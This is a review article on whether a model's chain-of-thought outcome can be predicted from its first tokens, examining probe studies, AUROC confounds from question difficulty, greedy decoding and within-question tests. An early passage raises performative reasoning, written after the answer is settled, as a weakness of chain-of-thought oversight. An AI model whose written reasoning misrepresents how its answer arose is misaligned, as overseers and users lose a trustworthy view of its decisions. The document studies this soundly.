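# Can the outcome of a chain of thought be predicted from its first tokens, and does that show early commitment?

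## What is predicted, from what, and what commitment would mean

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), but several studies report that its outcome can be predicted fairly well from the first few tokens or from the model's internal state at that point. Some readers conclude that the model settles on its answer early and that much of the later reasoning has no effect on it. Others suspect that the predictors have only learned to recognise hard questions.

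*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) describes a typical experiment. A model starts solving a problem from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems graded by difficulty. After the model has written four tokens, a simple classifier predicts from its internal state whether the final answer, which may be hundreds of tokens away, will be right. The classifier does much better than chance. David presents the experiment as a test of how early a model "internally commits to an eventual outcome". Whether such a prediction can show commitment depends on what the classifier predicts, what it predicts from, and what "commits" means.

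The plainest reason to care whether a model settles its answer early is money. Every token takes computation, so a model that has settled its answer after fifty tokens could stop there, and a model on its way to a wrong answer could start again. Early commitment also matters for oversight, because developers read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to catch bad reasoning before it leads to a bad action. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) calls the chain of thought "an Imperfect Oversight Channel" in its subtitle. If a model writes reasoning after its answer has settled, an overseer may learn little from it about where the answer came from, and so may a user who takes the text as an explanation.

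### How a model writes, and how a probe reads it

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the system draws one token from that distribution, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The model's earlier output therefore becomes part of its input, so the model can use an intermediate result from the first line when generating the second.

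Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each token a score z, and at temperature T the probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T). Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

A prefix is the question plus the first t tokens of the chain of thought. A rollout is one sampled continuation from the question or a prefix to a final answer.

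The model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a long vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on many of these vectors to predict something about the output. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. A successful linear probe shows that the hidden state contains the information in an easily extracted form, but does not show whether the model uses it.

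Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains it for medical tests as the probability that a randomly drawn patient has a higher test value than a randomly drawn healthy person. For a probe that predicts success, it is the probability that a random correct rollout gets a higher score than a random incorrect one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In most experiments, the two rollouts being compared answer different questions, so a probe that can only tell easy questions from hard ones will rank many pairs correctly.

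A within-question test removes this advantage by comparing several attempts at the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. Bulut (2026) explains in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a predictor whose score depends only on the question gives every attempt at that question the same score, so all its comparisons are ties and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

### What a predictor predicts, and what it may be reading

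Correctness prediction means predicting whether the final answer will be right. Answer prediction means predicting which final answer the model will give, right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a hard integral in one attempt out of ten and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other nine. A predictor that always outputs "wrong" would be accurate nine times in ten without indicating which answer the model will give. Conversely, someone could confidently predict that a model will name Sydney as the capital of Australia without knowing whether Sydney is correct. Commitment concerns which answer the model will give, so a correctness probe provides only indirect evidence of it.

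Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, also distinguish the answer a model will eventually give from the answer it currently favours. After ten tokens, the favoured answer may differ from both the correct answer and the final one. To find the favoured answer, experimenters often cut off the reasoning and make the model answer at once (a forced answer).

A predictor may use the question, the visible opening text or the hidden states. These inputs overlap, since the model computes its hidden state after four tokens using only the question and those tokens. A probe on that state may be detecting the question's topic, its difficulty, a telling first phrase, or some sign of how this particular attempt will go, and a single score is not enough to distinguish them. To separate them, a researcher has to make the same prediction from the question alone and measure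 how much the later material improves it. Bulut's question-only baseline, for example, uses the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, and simple counts such as the number of characters and numerals in the problem, all available before the model writes anything. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the question would be a stronger baseline, since that state can encode features of the problem that such counts miss.

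### Four claims

Let X be the question, R the opening tokens of the chain of thought and A the final answer. P(A|X) is the distribution of answers over many rollouts from the question. P(A|X,R) is the distribution over rollouts that all continue from the same opening. Discussions of early prediction often run together four claims:

1. The question alone fixes the answer: P(A|X) is already concentrated on one answer.
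2. The opening adds information: P(A|X,R) differs from P(A|X).
3. The answer is readable from the hidden state: a probe can recover A from it.
4. The model is committed: A would stay the same if the later reasoning were different.

Anyone with enough rollouts can check the first two by counting. Readability depends on the probe as well as the model, because a stronger classifier may find what a linear one misses. Commitment is a claim about what would happen if someone intervened. If S is the reasoning still to come, the claim is that P(A|X,R,do(S=s)) is the same for different texts s, where "do" means that an experimenter inserts the text instead of letting the model write it. The range of texts needs some limit, because few models would still give the same answer after a passage that states a different one, and it is debatable whether that should count against commitment.

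An answer can be predictable from the question and readable from the hidden state without the model being committed to it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Asked for 47 + 38, a model adds the ones, writes down the carry, then adds the tens. In 98 of 100 rollouts it writes a carry of 1 and answers 85. In the other two it mistakenly writes a carry of 0 and answers 75. P(A=85|X) is therefore 0.98. The hidden state at the end of the question contains both numbers, so a probe that has learned to extract sums from such states outputs 85 and is right in 98 of 100 rollouts. But if we take a rollout in which the model wrote a carry of 1, change the carry to 0 and let the model continue, it adds 4, 3 and 0 and answers 75. The model was not committed to 85, because its answer still depended on the carry. The answer was predictable only because the carry was.

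In this example, how much the opening helps predict the answer depends on its length. If every rollout begins by announcing that it will start with the ones column, those words add no information, and the probability of 85 stays at 0.98. Once the model has written the carry, the probability is 1 or 0. An experimenter who samples a hundred continuations from the opening announcement will get 85 about 98 times and may mistake this for commitment, because the model so rarely writes the reasoning that would have changed its answer. The experimenter can detect that the answer depends on the reasoning only by altering the text.

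Commitment can also occur when the question doesn't determine the answer. A model might open its reply to a yes-or-no question with "Yes" in half of its rollouts and "No" in the other half, then defend whichever word it wrote. P(A|X) is evenly split, but after the first word the answer is certain, and replacing the argument that follows never changes it.

Addition is convenient for experiments too, because the correct carries are always known. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, uses it to test separately whether a probe can read the carries from the hidden states and whether changing a carry there changes the digit it should. One way to test the second is steering, in which the experimenter adds a vector to the model's hidden states during generation to see whether that direction affects behaviour. Other experimenters edit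 the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) alters a step in the written reasoning and examines, among other outcomes, whether the model bypasses the error or propagates it. If the error reaches the answer, that is good evidence against commitment. A bypass is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the altered step because its answer was already settled, or it may have noticed the error and redone the calculation, in which case the later reasoning did help produce the answer.

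Readability has another weakness as evidence for commitment. Reasoning often names several candidate answers, and just before the model writes one, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may therefore be picking up the next candidate the model will mention, whether or not the model ends up choosing it.

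### Other meanings of "commitment"

In the fourth claim, commitment means that the final answer no longer depends on the reasoning the model has yet to write. Papers on the subject often use the word for something weaker or different.

Zhang and colleagues define commitment through the model's current preference. For a yes-or-no question, they compute the log-probability the model would assign to a "yes" verdict at each token, minus the log-probability of a "no". The commitment time is the first moment, before the answer appears in the text, when this difference favours the eventual answer by a set margin and after which it never switches to favouring the other answer. Their usual margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88% for the favoured answer. They can identify this time only in hindsight, and they state that a stable preference does not prove the later text causally irrelevant.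 In the sum above, the model could favour 85 by this measure from the first token to the last while its answer still depended on the carry.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) defines commitment as the probability that a forced answer at a given point would be correct. It defines the "verdict" as the probability that the answer will be correct if the model continues to the end. In the paper's example, two chains of thought each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but a forced answer now would be correct 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Stopping now would therefore improve the chance of a correct answer in the first and reduce it in the second. On this definition, every chain of thought has a commitment value at every point, even when the model is about to change its answer.

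David uses "commitment" more loosely. The probe predicts from the hidden state whether the answer is correct, which is the third claim with a different target. The experiment does not change the reasoning that follows.

### Why temperature matters

Under greedy decoding, the question and the tokens so far determine each next token, so the opening and the answer are both functions of the question, R = r(X) and A = a(X). This makes two of the four claims trivial. P(A|X) puts all its weight on one answer for every question, even questions the model would answer inconsistently at a higher temperature. And the opening cannot add information, since anyone able to compute a(X) would already know the answer. The same holds for whether the answer is correct.

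David's models used greedy decoding, so the question already determined anything the classifier gained from those four tokens. This also rules out a within-question test, because a second attempt would repeat the first word for word. Zhang and colleagues describe a related mistake. If one cuts a greedy chain of thought at any point and lets the model continue greedily, it reproduces the original ending. This agreement follows from the procedure and is not evidence of commitment.

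The opening can still make the outcome easier to read. In standard information theory, processing a signal never increases the information it carries about something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, observe that this assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message and its plain text may be equivalent for such an observer, but anyone else can predict far more from the plain text. They therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. For a signal Z and a target Y,

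I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average log loss (a penalty for putting low probability on what actually happens) that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees Z, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can achieve without Z. Processing can increase this quantity, as decryption does.

If V is the family of linear probes, the hidden state after four tokens may well predict the outcome better than the hidden state at the end of the question. The model has done more computation by then, and its first words may show what kind of problem it has taken the question to be. Greedy decoding fixes the outcome before the first token, so a rise in probe accuracy over the first tokens shows only that the outcome has become more accessible to the probe.

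Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces much of the variation to server load, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together and therefore the order in which it adds rounded numbers. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, find that the same model and prompt can produce different outputs under two 16-bit number formats, because one changed token can alter the rest of the text. An opening might then carry a little information about which output the model produces, but this variation is accidental and a poor substitute for deliberate sampling.

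At temperatures above zero, a model's attempts at the same question differ, so it may solve a problem in half of its rollouts and fail in the rest. If a predictor can separate the successes from the failures by their first few tokens, those tokens contain information about the outcome that no measure of the question's difficulty could provide.

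## Probes that predict whether the answer will be correct

Most probes in this literature predict whether the answer will be correct rather than what it will be, partly because researchers can easily label correctness by comparing each final answer with a reference. The probes can use hidden states from any point between the last token of the question and the last token of the reasoning.

### Four tokens into the chain

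David gave two open models, each with about eight billion parameters, 1,500 problems from MATH, half from its two easiest levels and half from its two hardest. Qwen3-8B has special training for reasoning, and David included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check that the signal also appears in a model without it. Each model wrote one chain of thought per problem, using greedy decoding. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones.

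At ten prefix lengths between 4 and 512 tokens, David pooled the model's final-layer hidden states for the last four tokens and compressed them to at most 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. David then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to predict success on 80% of the problems and tested it on the other 20%. After four tokens, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. The AUROC stayed around 0.8 until about the hundredth token.

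The four-token AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. By 32 tokens, these figures had risen to 0.84 and 0.76. The pooled four-token AUROC, 0.84, is higher than either four-token figure because of how David built the sample. Qwen3-8B's success rates imply that about 60% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC match a correct answer to an easy problem with a wrong answer to a hard one. A predictor given only which half of the sample a problem came from, easy or hard, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.77 and an accuracy of 76.5%, about the same accuracy as the probe. The separate figures for easy and hard problems are therefore more informative than the pooled one. They show that the probe picks up more than whether a problem is in the easy or hard half, although problems within each half still differ in difficulty.

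David compares the probe with two simple signals: the entropy of the next-token distribution (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) and the length of the prefix. Together they reach at most 0.59, at eight tokens, which is a weak baseline. Every prefix cut at eight tokens has the same length, so length cannot rank them. Neither signal measures how well the question alone predicts whether the answer will be correct.

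The probe's performance declines at longer prefixes, which David attributes to a selection effect. A chain that finishes after 100 tokens has no hidden state at token 128, so it drops out of the sample, and the chains that finish early mostly belong to easy problems. Only 566 of the 1,500 prefixes remain at token 512. The remaining problems are harder and the model gets most of them wrong, so the probe gains much less from telling easy problems from hard ones. Two further results support this explanation. Within each half of the sample, accuracy stays roughly level as the prefix grows. When David restricts the analysis to long chains, the early AUROC is still above 0.84.

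### Before the first token

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, again with greedy decoding, on three collections of mathematics problems: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises in English translation) and Olympiad (competition problems). For each model and collection, they used 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples, half of them solved correctly, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their probe is a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model that classifies text well, on the text alone.

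| Model and problems | Average chain length (tokens) | BERT, before generation | Probe, before generation | Probe, at end of chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 287 | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama, cn-k12 | 327 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 402 | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 255 | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, cn-k12 | 305 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 368 | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |

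Before generation begins, the probe beats BERT in all six cases, so the hidden state contains information that BERT could not extract from the wording. But the margins are modest, the smallest being 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 test problems, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 1.5 points. On the Olympiad problems, a classifier with no access to the model's internals correctly predicts whether the model will succeed almost 70% of the time.

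Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a signal of this kind carries over from one subject to another. For each of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed a "correctness direction", the difference between the average hidden state at the end of questions the model answered correctly and the average for questions it got wrong. A question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. Directions found on trivia questions predicted success on other trivia (AUROC 0.73 to 0.83), on naming the country a city is in (0.73 to 0.88) and on simple sums (0.78 to 0.86). On GSM8K, which contains school word problems that take several steps, their AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60.

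David presents probing during the chain of thought as a way to fix this weakness on mathematics. But part of the weakness is that the direction transfers poorly from other datasets. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the direction from GSM8K itself, its accuracy rose from about 50%, which appears to be chance, to between 65% and 67%. Their prompts also asked for an immediate answer, with worked examples that go straight from question to number. The models therefore had to solve multi-step problems without writing a chain of thought, and they solved only 11% to 44% of them. The result may not apply to a model that can write out its steps.

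Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, provide a closer comparison with David. They trained linear classifiers directly on mathematics problems and, like Afzal and colleagues, used hidden states from before generation. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, the AUROC averaged 0.84 across MATH, GSM8K and problems from a 2025 competition, the same as David's figure after four tokens. The exact match is a coincidence, since the models and problem sets differ, and two other models scored 0.79 and 0.68. Still, David has no measurement at zero tokens, so the 0.84 after four tokens is no evidence that those tokens improved the prediction.

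### What a 512-token limit does to the labels

David stopped generation after 512 tokens, as did Afzal and colleagues. David does not state how chains that reached this limit were labelled. "Wrong" is the natural default, since a grader would find no final answer. If so, some chains were labelled "wrong" only because the model did not finish.

If the published numbers all describe Qwen3-8B, they allow a rough upper estimate of the share of wrong labels that come from unfinished chains. The model's success rates imply about 879 correct answers and 621 wrong ones, and 566 chains reach the 512-token limit. If none of those 566 had given an answer by then, they would account for about nine in ten of the wrong labels. The true share could be a good deal lower, because a model can state its answer and then keep checking it until the limit. This is an inference from the stated setup, and David reports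 no such count.

If the share is large, the probe is mostly predicting whether the model will finish within 512 tokens. A hidden state could encode how long a solution will be without encoding whether it will be right. The limit would also add to the late decline in David's curve, because it would be part of the reason that chains longer than 256 tokens are wrong more often.

The results of Afzal and colleagues also fit the suspicion that the probes partly predict which chains will reach the length limit. For both models, the probe's accuracy before generation rises with average chain length, from AQuA to cn-k12 to Olympiad. But harder problems also produce longer chains, so difficulty could explain the rise, and three datasets are too few to separate the two explanations.

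The effect of a token limit varies by model. Bulut tested two small models under several limits on problems of intermediate difficulty, excluding those they could solve almost immediately. Ministral-3 3B reliably solved none of the problems at 1,024 tokens and 79% at 8,192, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10% to 12%.

Excluding unfinished chains is not a full solution, because the results would then describe only the problems on which the model finishes. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) excluded them from parts of its analysis, as *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) points out. When Nwadike and colleagues reproduced the setup with one model on competition problems, 56.7% of the chains exceeded the 10,000-token limit. It would be better to report finished wrong answers and unfinished chains separately.

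### Whether more reasoning makes the outcome easier to predict

If the outcome depends on how the reasoning goes, a probe should become more accurate as it sees more of the reasoning. Afzal and colleagues tested this by training probes at every tenth of the chain. For Llama, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 69.4% on AQuA, but it did not improve on the Olympiad problems and rose by less than two percentage points on cn-k12. On those last two datasets, the early hidden states also resembled the final ones more closely than they did on AQuA. They suggest that the model may already be doing part of the final calculation at those early points.

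Their own follow-up gives that idea little support. When they forced Llama to answer halfway through its reasoning, the answer matched its final one on only 28 of 100 Olympiad problems and 42 of 100 cn-k12 problems. So the prediction of success had stopped improving while the answer, at least as elicited by this prompt, was still changing. A probe that only detected question difficulty from the start would produce the same flat curve.

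The steepest rise in their data is for Mistral on AQuA, where the probe's accuracy jumps from 67.4% to 80.2% over the last tenth of the chain. BERT also improves towards the end. The text of the solutions explains the rise. Afzal and colleagues found that Mistral's wrong solutions often end with a remark that the question or its options must contain a mistake, which a classifier can use without access to the model's internals.

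Even within one model family, the signal of correctness can be strongest at different points in the chain. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided chains of thought into steps and scored the hidden state at each. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average scores of right and wrong chains were furthest apart at the first step. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 at the first step to 0.38 later in the chain. For the 3B model, the first step alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 for the complete chain and 0.59 for a classifier trained on the words of the first step. These results suggest that the first step contains nearly all of the signal, but the first-step figure comes from only 89 problems and has a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84. On a different set of 200 problems, the full-chain probe scored 0.95.

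Lugoloobi and colleagues varied how much reasoning follows the question, using the low, medium and high reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. As they raised the setting, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe on the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The outcome may depend less on the question when the model reasons more. The information may also still have been there in a form that is harder for a linear probe to detect, since a more flexible probe scored 0.76 at the high setting.

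In models trained for long reasoning, probe performance changes unevenly along the chain. In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues predicted whether the next intermediate answer in a long chain would be right. Prediction accuracy improved mostly in the first and last tenths of the stretch leading up to that answer. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), the AUROC for predicting final correctness falls and then rises along the chain.

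Nwadike and colleagues found a much clearer rise in a much simpler setting. They trained a model with only three million parameters from scratch on a version of the Countdown numbers puzzle, in which the player combines some of six given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one solution is 10 × 50 = 500, then 500 − 75 = 425. The model writes out each move and the remaining numbers, inserts a special marker whenever it abandons a line and goes back, and finishes with an expression that should equal the target. It succeeds about 71% of the time. On 16,114 held-out chains, linear probes predicted success better than chance early on. Their performance then dipped slightly before improving steadily to an AUROC of about 0.94.

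Several features of this setting make a rising curve likely. It is hard to tell from a Countdown puzzle's six numbers and target whether a small model will solve it, whereas David's sample mixes very easy problems with very hard ones, so the question alone carries a lot of information about the outcome. Each written move in Countdown also either keeps the target reachable or makes it unreachable until the model backtracks, and the text records the numbers that remain. By the end the text contains the solution, so reaching 0.94 there is closer to grading a finished answer than to predicting one.

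Nwadike and colleagues also measure position as a fraction of the completed chain, whereas David counts tokens. Every chain then contributes to every point on the curve, which avoids David's selection effect. But the fraction is unknown while the model is still writing, and it can leak the chain's final length. A chain with 40 tokens at its 10% mark will end at about 400, so a probe that can read the token position from the hidden state can infer the final length, which often correlates with failure. The same applies to the intermediate points that Afzal and colleagues measured. Nwadike and colleagues repeated their analysis without the chains that backtracked more than eight times and got nearly the same curve, so unusually long chains are unlikely to have caused the rise.

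They then tried to raise the success rate by steering at many places in the model, using directions from several methods, and found no consistent benefit. In one of the better results, on 256 problems, steering corrected five wrong answers and made three right answers wrong.

### One attempt per question

In the experiments of David, Afzal and colleagues, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the models answered each question once, with greedy decoding, so the data cannot show whether a probe separates good from bad attempts at the same question. Suppose a probe gives a high score to a chain about a quadratic equation, which reaches the right answer, and a low score to one about tiling a floor, which reaches a wrong answer. The probe may have detected how well each chain started, or it may have detected only the kind of problem. In the second case it would have given the same high score to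 a failed attempt at the quadratic, but the data contain no such attempt to check. Adding more questions with one attempt each, or using a better probe, would not fix this.

Repeated sampling does help, but results so far are mixed. Bulut reconstructed David's probe on data with 256 attempts per question. At four tokens, it scored 0.849 across questions but 0.496, or chance, between attempts at the same question. By contrast, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that reuse the same layers several times, reports that hidden states early in the reasoning can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

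## Question difficulty as the rival explanation

The main alternative to early commitment as an explanation for early prediction is that probes detect which questions a model tends to get right. The scores most studies report cannot rule this out.

### Why a pooled score hides difficulty

Bulut shows the problem by counting pairs. Take every attempt at every question, and pair each correct attempt with each wrong one. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the correct attempt has the higher score, with ties counting half. Some pairs contain two attempts at the same question, and the rest contain attempts at different questions. If question i has cᵢ correct attempts and wᵢ wrong ones, the share of same-question pairs is

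λ = Σ cᵢwᵢ / (Σ cᵢ × Σ wᵢ).

The AUROC over all pairs, called the pooled AUROC, is then a weighted average:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between.

AUROC_within covers the same-question pairs and AUROC_between covers the others.

Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each and solves the first question nine times and the second once. Pairing each of the ten correct attempts with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. Of these, 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18 are same-question pairs, so λ is 0.18. A predictor that scores every attempt at the first question 1 and every attempt at the second 0 ties on those 18 pairs. Each tie counts as half a point, for a total of 9. The predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, because each of the nine correct attempts at the first question is paired with nine wrong attempts at the second. It misranks only the pair with the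 correct attempt at the second question and the wrong attempt at the first. The pooled AUROC is therefore (9 + 81)/100 = 0.90, although the AUROC within each question is 0.5. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example.

If we replace the two questions with a thousand, half like the first and half like the second, and the model attempts each one once, the same predictor still has an expected AUROC of 0.90. But no question has both a correct and a wrong attempt, so λ is zero and the score contains no same-question comparisons. David's experiment, like most of those in the previous section, has this design.

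Repeated attempts at each question do little to rule out difficulty as the explanation if the researcher reports only the pooled score. Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models many times on each of a set of competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, 99% of the pairs of correct and incorrect attempts still came from different questions. For one measure of the model's confidence, the AUROC was 0.583 on same-question pairs and 0.801 on different-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, which barely reflects the weaker same-question result.

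A pooled score could still be evidence about individual attempts if it exceeded the best score a predictor could get from the question alone. In the two-question example, that best score is 0.90. Estimating it for a real benchmark takes many attempts per question. For a model that uses greedy decoding, as David's did, it is 1, because the question determines the outcome.

### Bulut's prediction tests

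Bulut first tested whether using the early part of an attempt improves a prediction made from the question alone. The experiment ran Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, both compressed to 4-bit numbers, on problems from MATH. One classifier used only question features (difficulty level, topic and simple counts) and which model was answering. The other also used fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as the average entropy of the next-token distribution and how far the hidden state moved from one token to the next. Bulut pre-registered the classifiers and the success criterion before seeing any outcomes, then ran the test once on 17 held-out problems.

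The question-only classifier predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding the early signals raised it to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.054 to +0.167). Bulut also tried four other prefix lengths and a second outcome. Eight of the ten estimated changes were negative, and none was clearly different from zero.

This is weak evidence that the early signals are useless. The main comparison rests on 33 attempts, and its upper limit is still consistent with a substantial gain. When Bulut removed the difficulty level from both classifiers, the AUROC of the question-only classifier rose from 0.83 to 0.91, which shows how unstable the figures are. For Gemma, the question features alone ranked all 16 attempts perfectly, so nothing could have improved on them. For Ministral, the early signals raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76, but on only 17 attempts. Fifteen summary numbers are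 also much cruder than a probe on the whole hidden state.

Bulut next measured how well difficulty alone predicts success, using 192,315 solutions that the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by the share of DeepSeek-R1's other solutions to the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems there were only two solutions, so each was predicted to have the same outcome as the other. This method uses neither the text of the solution nor the question, yet its AUROC was 0.873. On 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, its AUROC was 0.917.

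Bulut compares the 0.873 with published scores for probes on internal states, which run from 0.79 to 0.95. But AUROC depends on the mix of questions, and a difficulty predictor will score higher on a benchmark that combines very easy and very hard problems than on a more uniform one. The 0.873 therefore doesn't prove that difficulty explains any particular published result, though it does show that a probe can score in this range without any information about the attempt.

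The most informative test is Bulut's reconstruction of David's four-token result. It uses a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Bulut ran the saved texts through a 4-bit version of the model to recover the hidden states, then used David's method to train a probe.

On eight attempts per problem, the four-token probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Bulut then tested the same probe within each of the 22 problems on which the model both succeeded and failed often enough to compare. Its average AUROC, weighted toward problems with more failures, was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527). Weighting by the number of pairs instead, as the formula for λ does, gives 0.515 (interval 0.481 to 0.562). The 22 problems contain 94% of all the failures in the collection, so leaving out the other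 problems excluded few failures.

| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Within-question AUROC, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

A probe trained on many different questions may learn to recognise difficulty, because that is the easiest way to reduce its error, and miss subtler signs of how an attempt is going. To address this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state, which removes what all attempts at that problem have in common, and trained a new probe on what was left (last column). This probe was also at chance after four tokens. At 32 tokens it reached 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), so there is some information about the attempt by then, but not much.

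Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. At four tokens, the probes averaged no better than chance, but three had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In the first two problems, failed attempts were typically between a quarter and a sixth as long as successful ones. The model sometimes answered with little reasoning, and the probes could already detect this from the first tokens. The AUROC of 0.78 is less secure, because the best of the 22 probes sometimes reached 0.76 when Bulut shuffled the labels. The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. Bulut ran this check and the retrained probe after seeing the main results.

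Bulut's pooled AUROC falls almost to chance within 16 tokens, whereas David's stayed around 0.8 until about token 100. The reconstruction therefore matches David's headline figure but not the rest of the curve. Bulut suggests that the hidden state reflects the question at first and that this information fades as the model writes. If so, it should have faded in David's experiment too. The two experiments used different models. David also stopped generation at 512 tokens, while the public collection allowed about 32,000, so David's probe may also have been predicting which attempts would reach the limit.

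Bulut's within-question result therefore rules out a large average effect for linear probes in one 7-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems. The hidden states are also approximate, since the compressed model's top-ranked next token matched the saved text only 91% of the time. Larger models, other subjects or other layers could give a different result.

### Other comparisons within a question

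Zhou and colleagues studied larger models, including Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that David used. They measured the model's certainty about each next token rather than training a probe, mainly using the gap between the scores of the most probable and the twentieth most probable token. Averaged over the first tokens of an attempt, this measure already helped to identify the questions a model was likely to get right, but it was close to chance at separating right from wrong attempts at the same question. It could separate those attempts mainly near their end. The pattern agrees with Bulut's, though a hidden state may contain information that next-token certainty does not.

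*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) finds that the first token of a solution is only weakly related to whether the solution is correct. In its example, solutions that begin with the nineteenth or twentieth most probable token reach the same correct answer as those that begin with the most probable ones.

Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, but only with a probe that reads the completed chain of thought. They sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems. In four ordinary models, wrong attempts had higher error scores than right ones, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrong attempts had slightly lower scores, but the difference was not statistically significant, with only 14 problems to compare. They did not make this comparison for their first-step AUROC of 0.79. Even the full-chain probe was poor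 at distinguishing right from wrong attempts at the same question. When it was used to select the best of twelve attempts, the selected answer was right 62% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B and 70% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 56% and 72% for a random choice.

The best evidence that the opening carries information about the attempt comes from Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The main task was a set of logic puzzles in which the model used a short list of facts and if-then rules to decide whether a claim was true, false or impossible to settle. The model attempted each puzzle four times.

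In earlier versions of the experiment, the probe used all the text before the final-answer line. Kirin later found that 56% of the usable attempts on one set of puzzles had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The 2026 version uses only the first 48 generated tokens and includes only attempts that have not stated an answer by that point. Kirin chose the 48-token limit without looking at which attempts were right.

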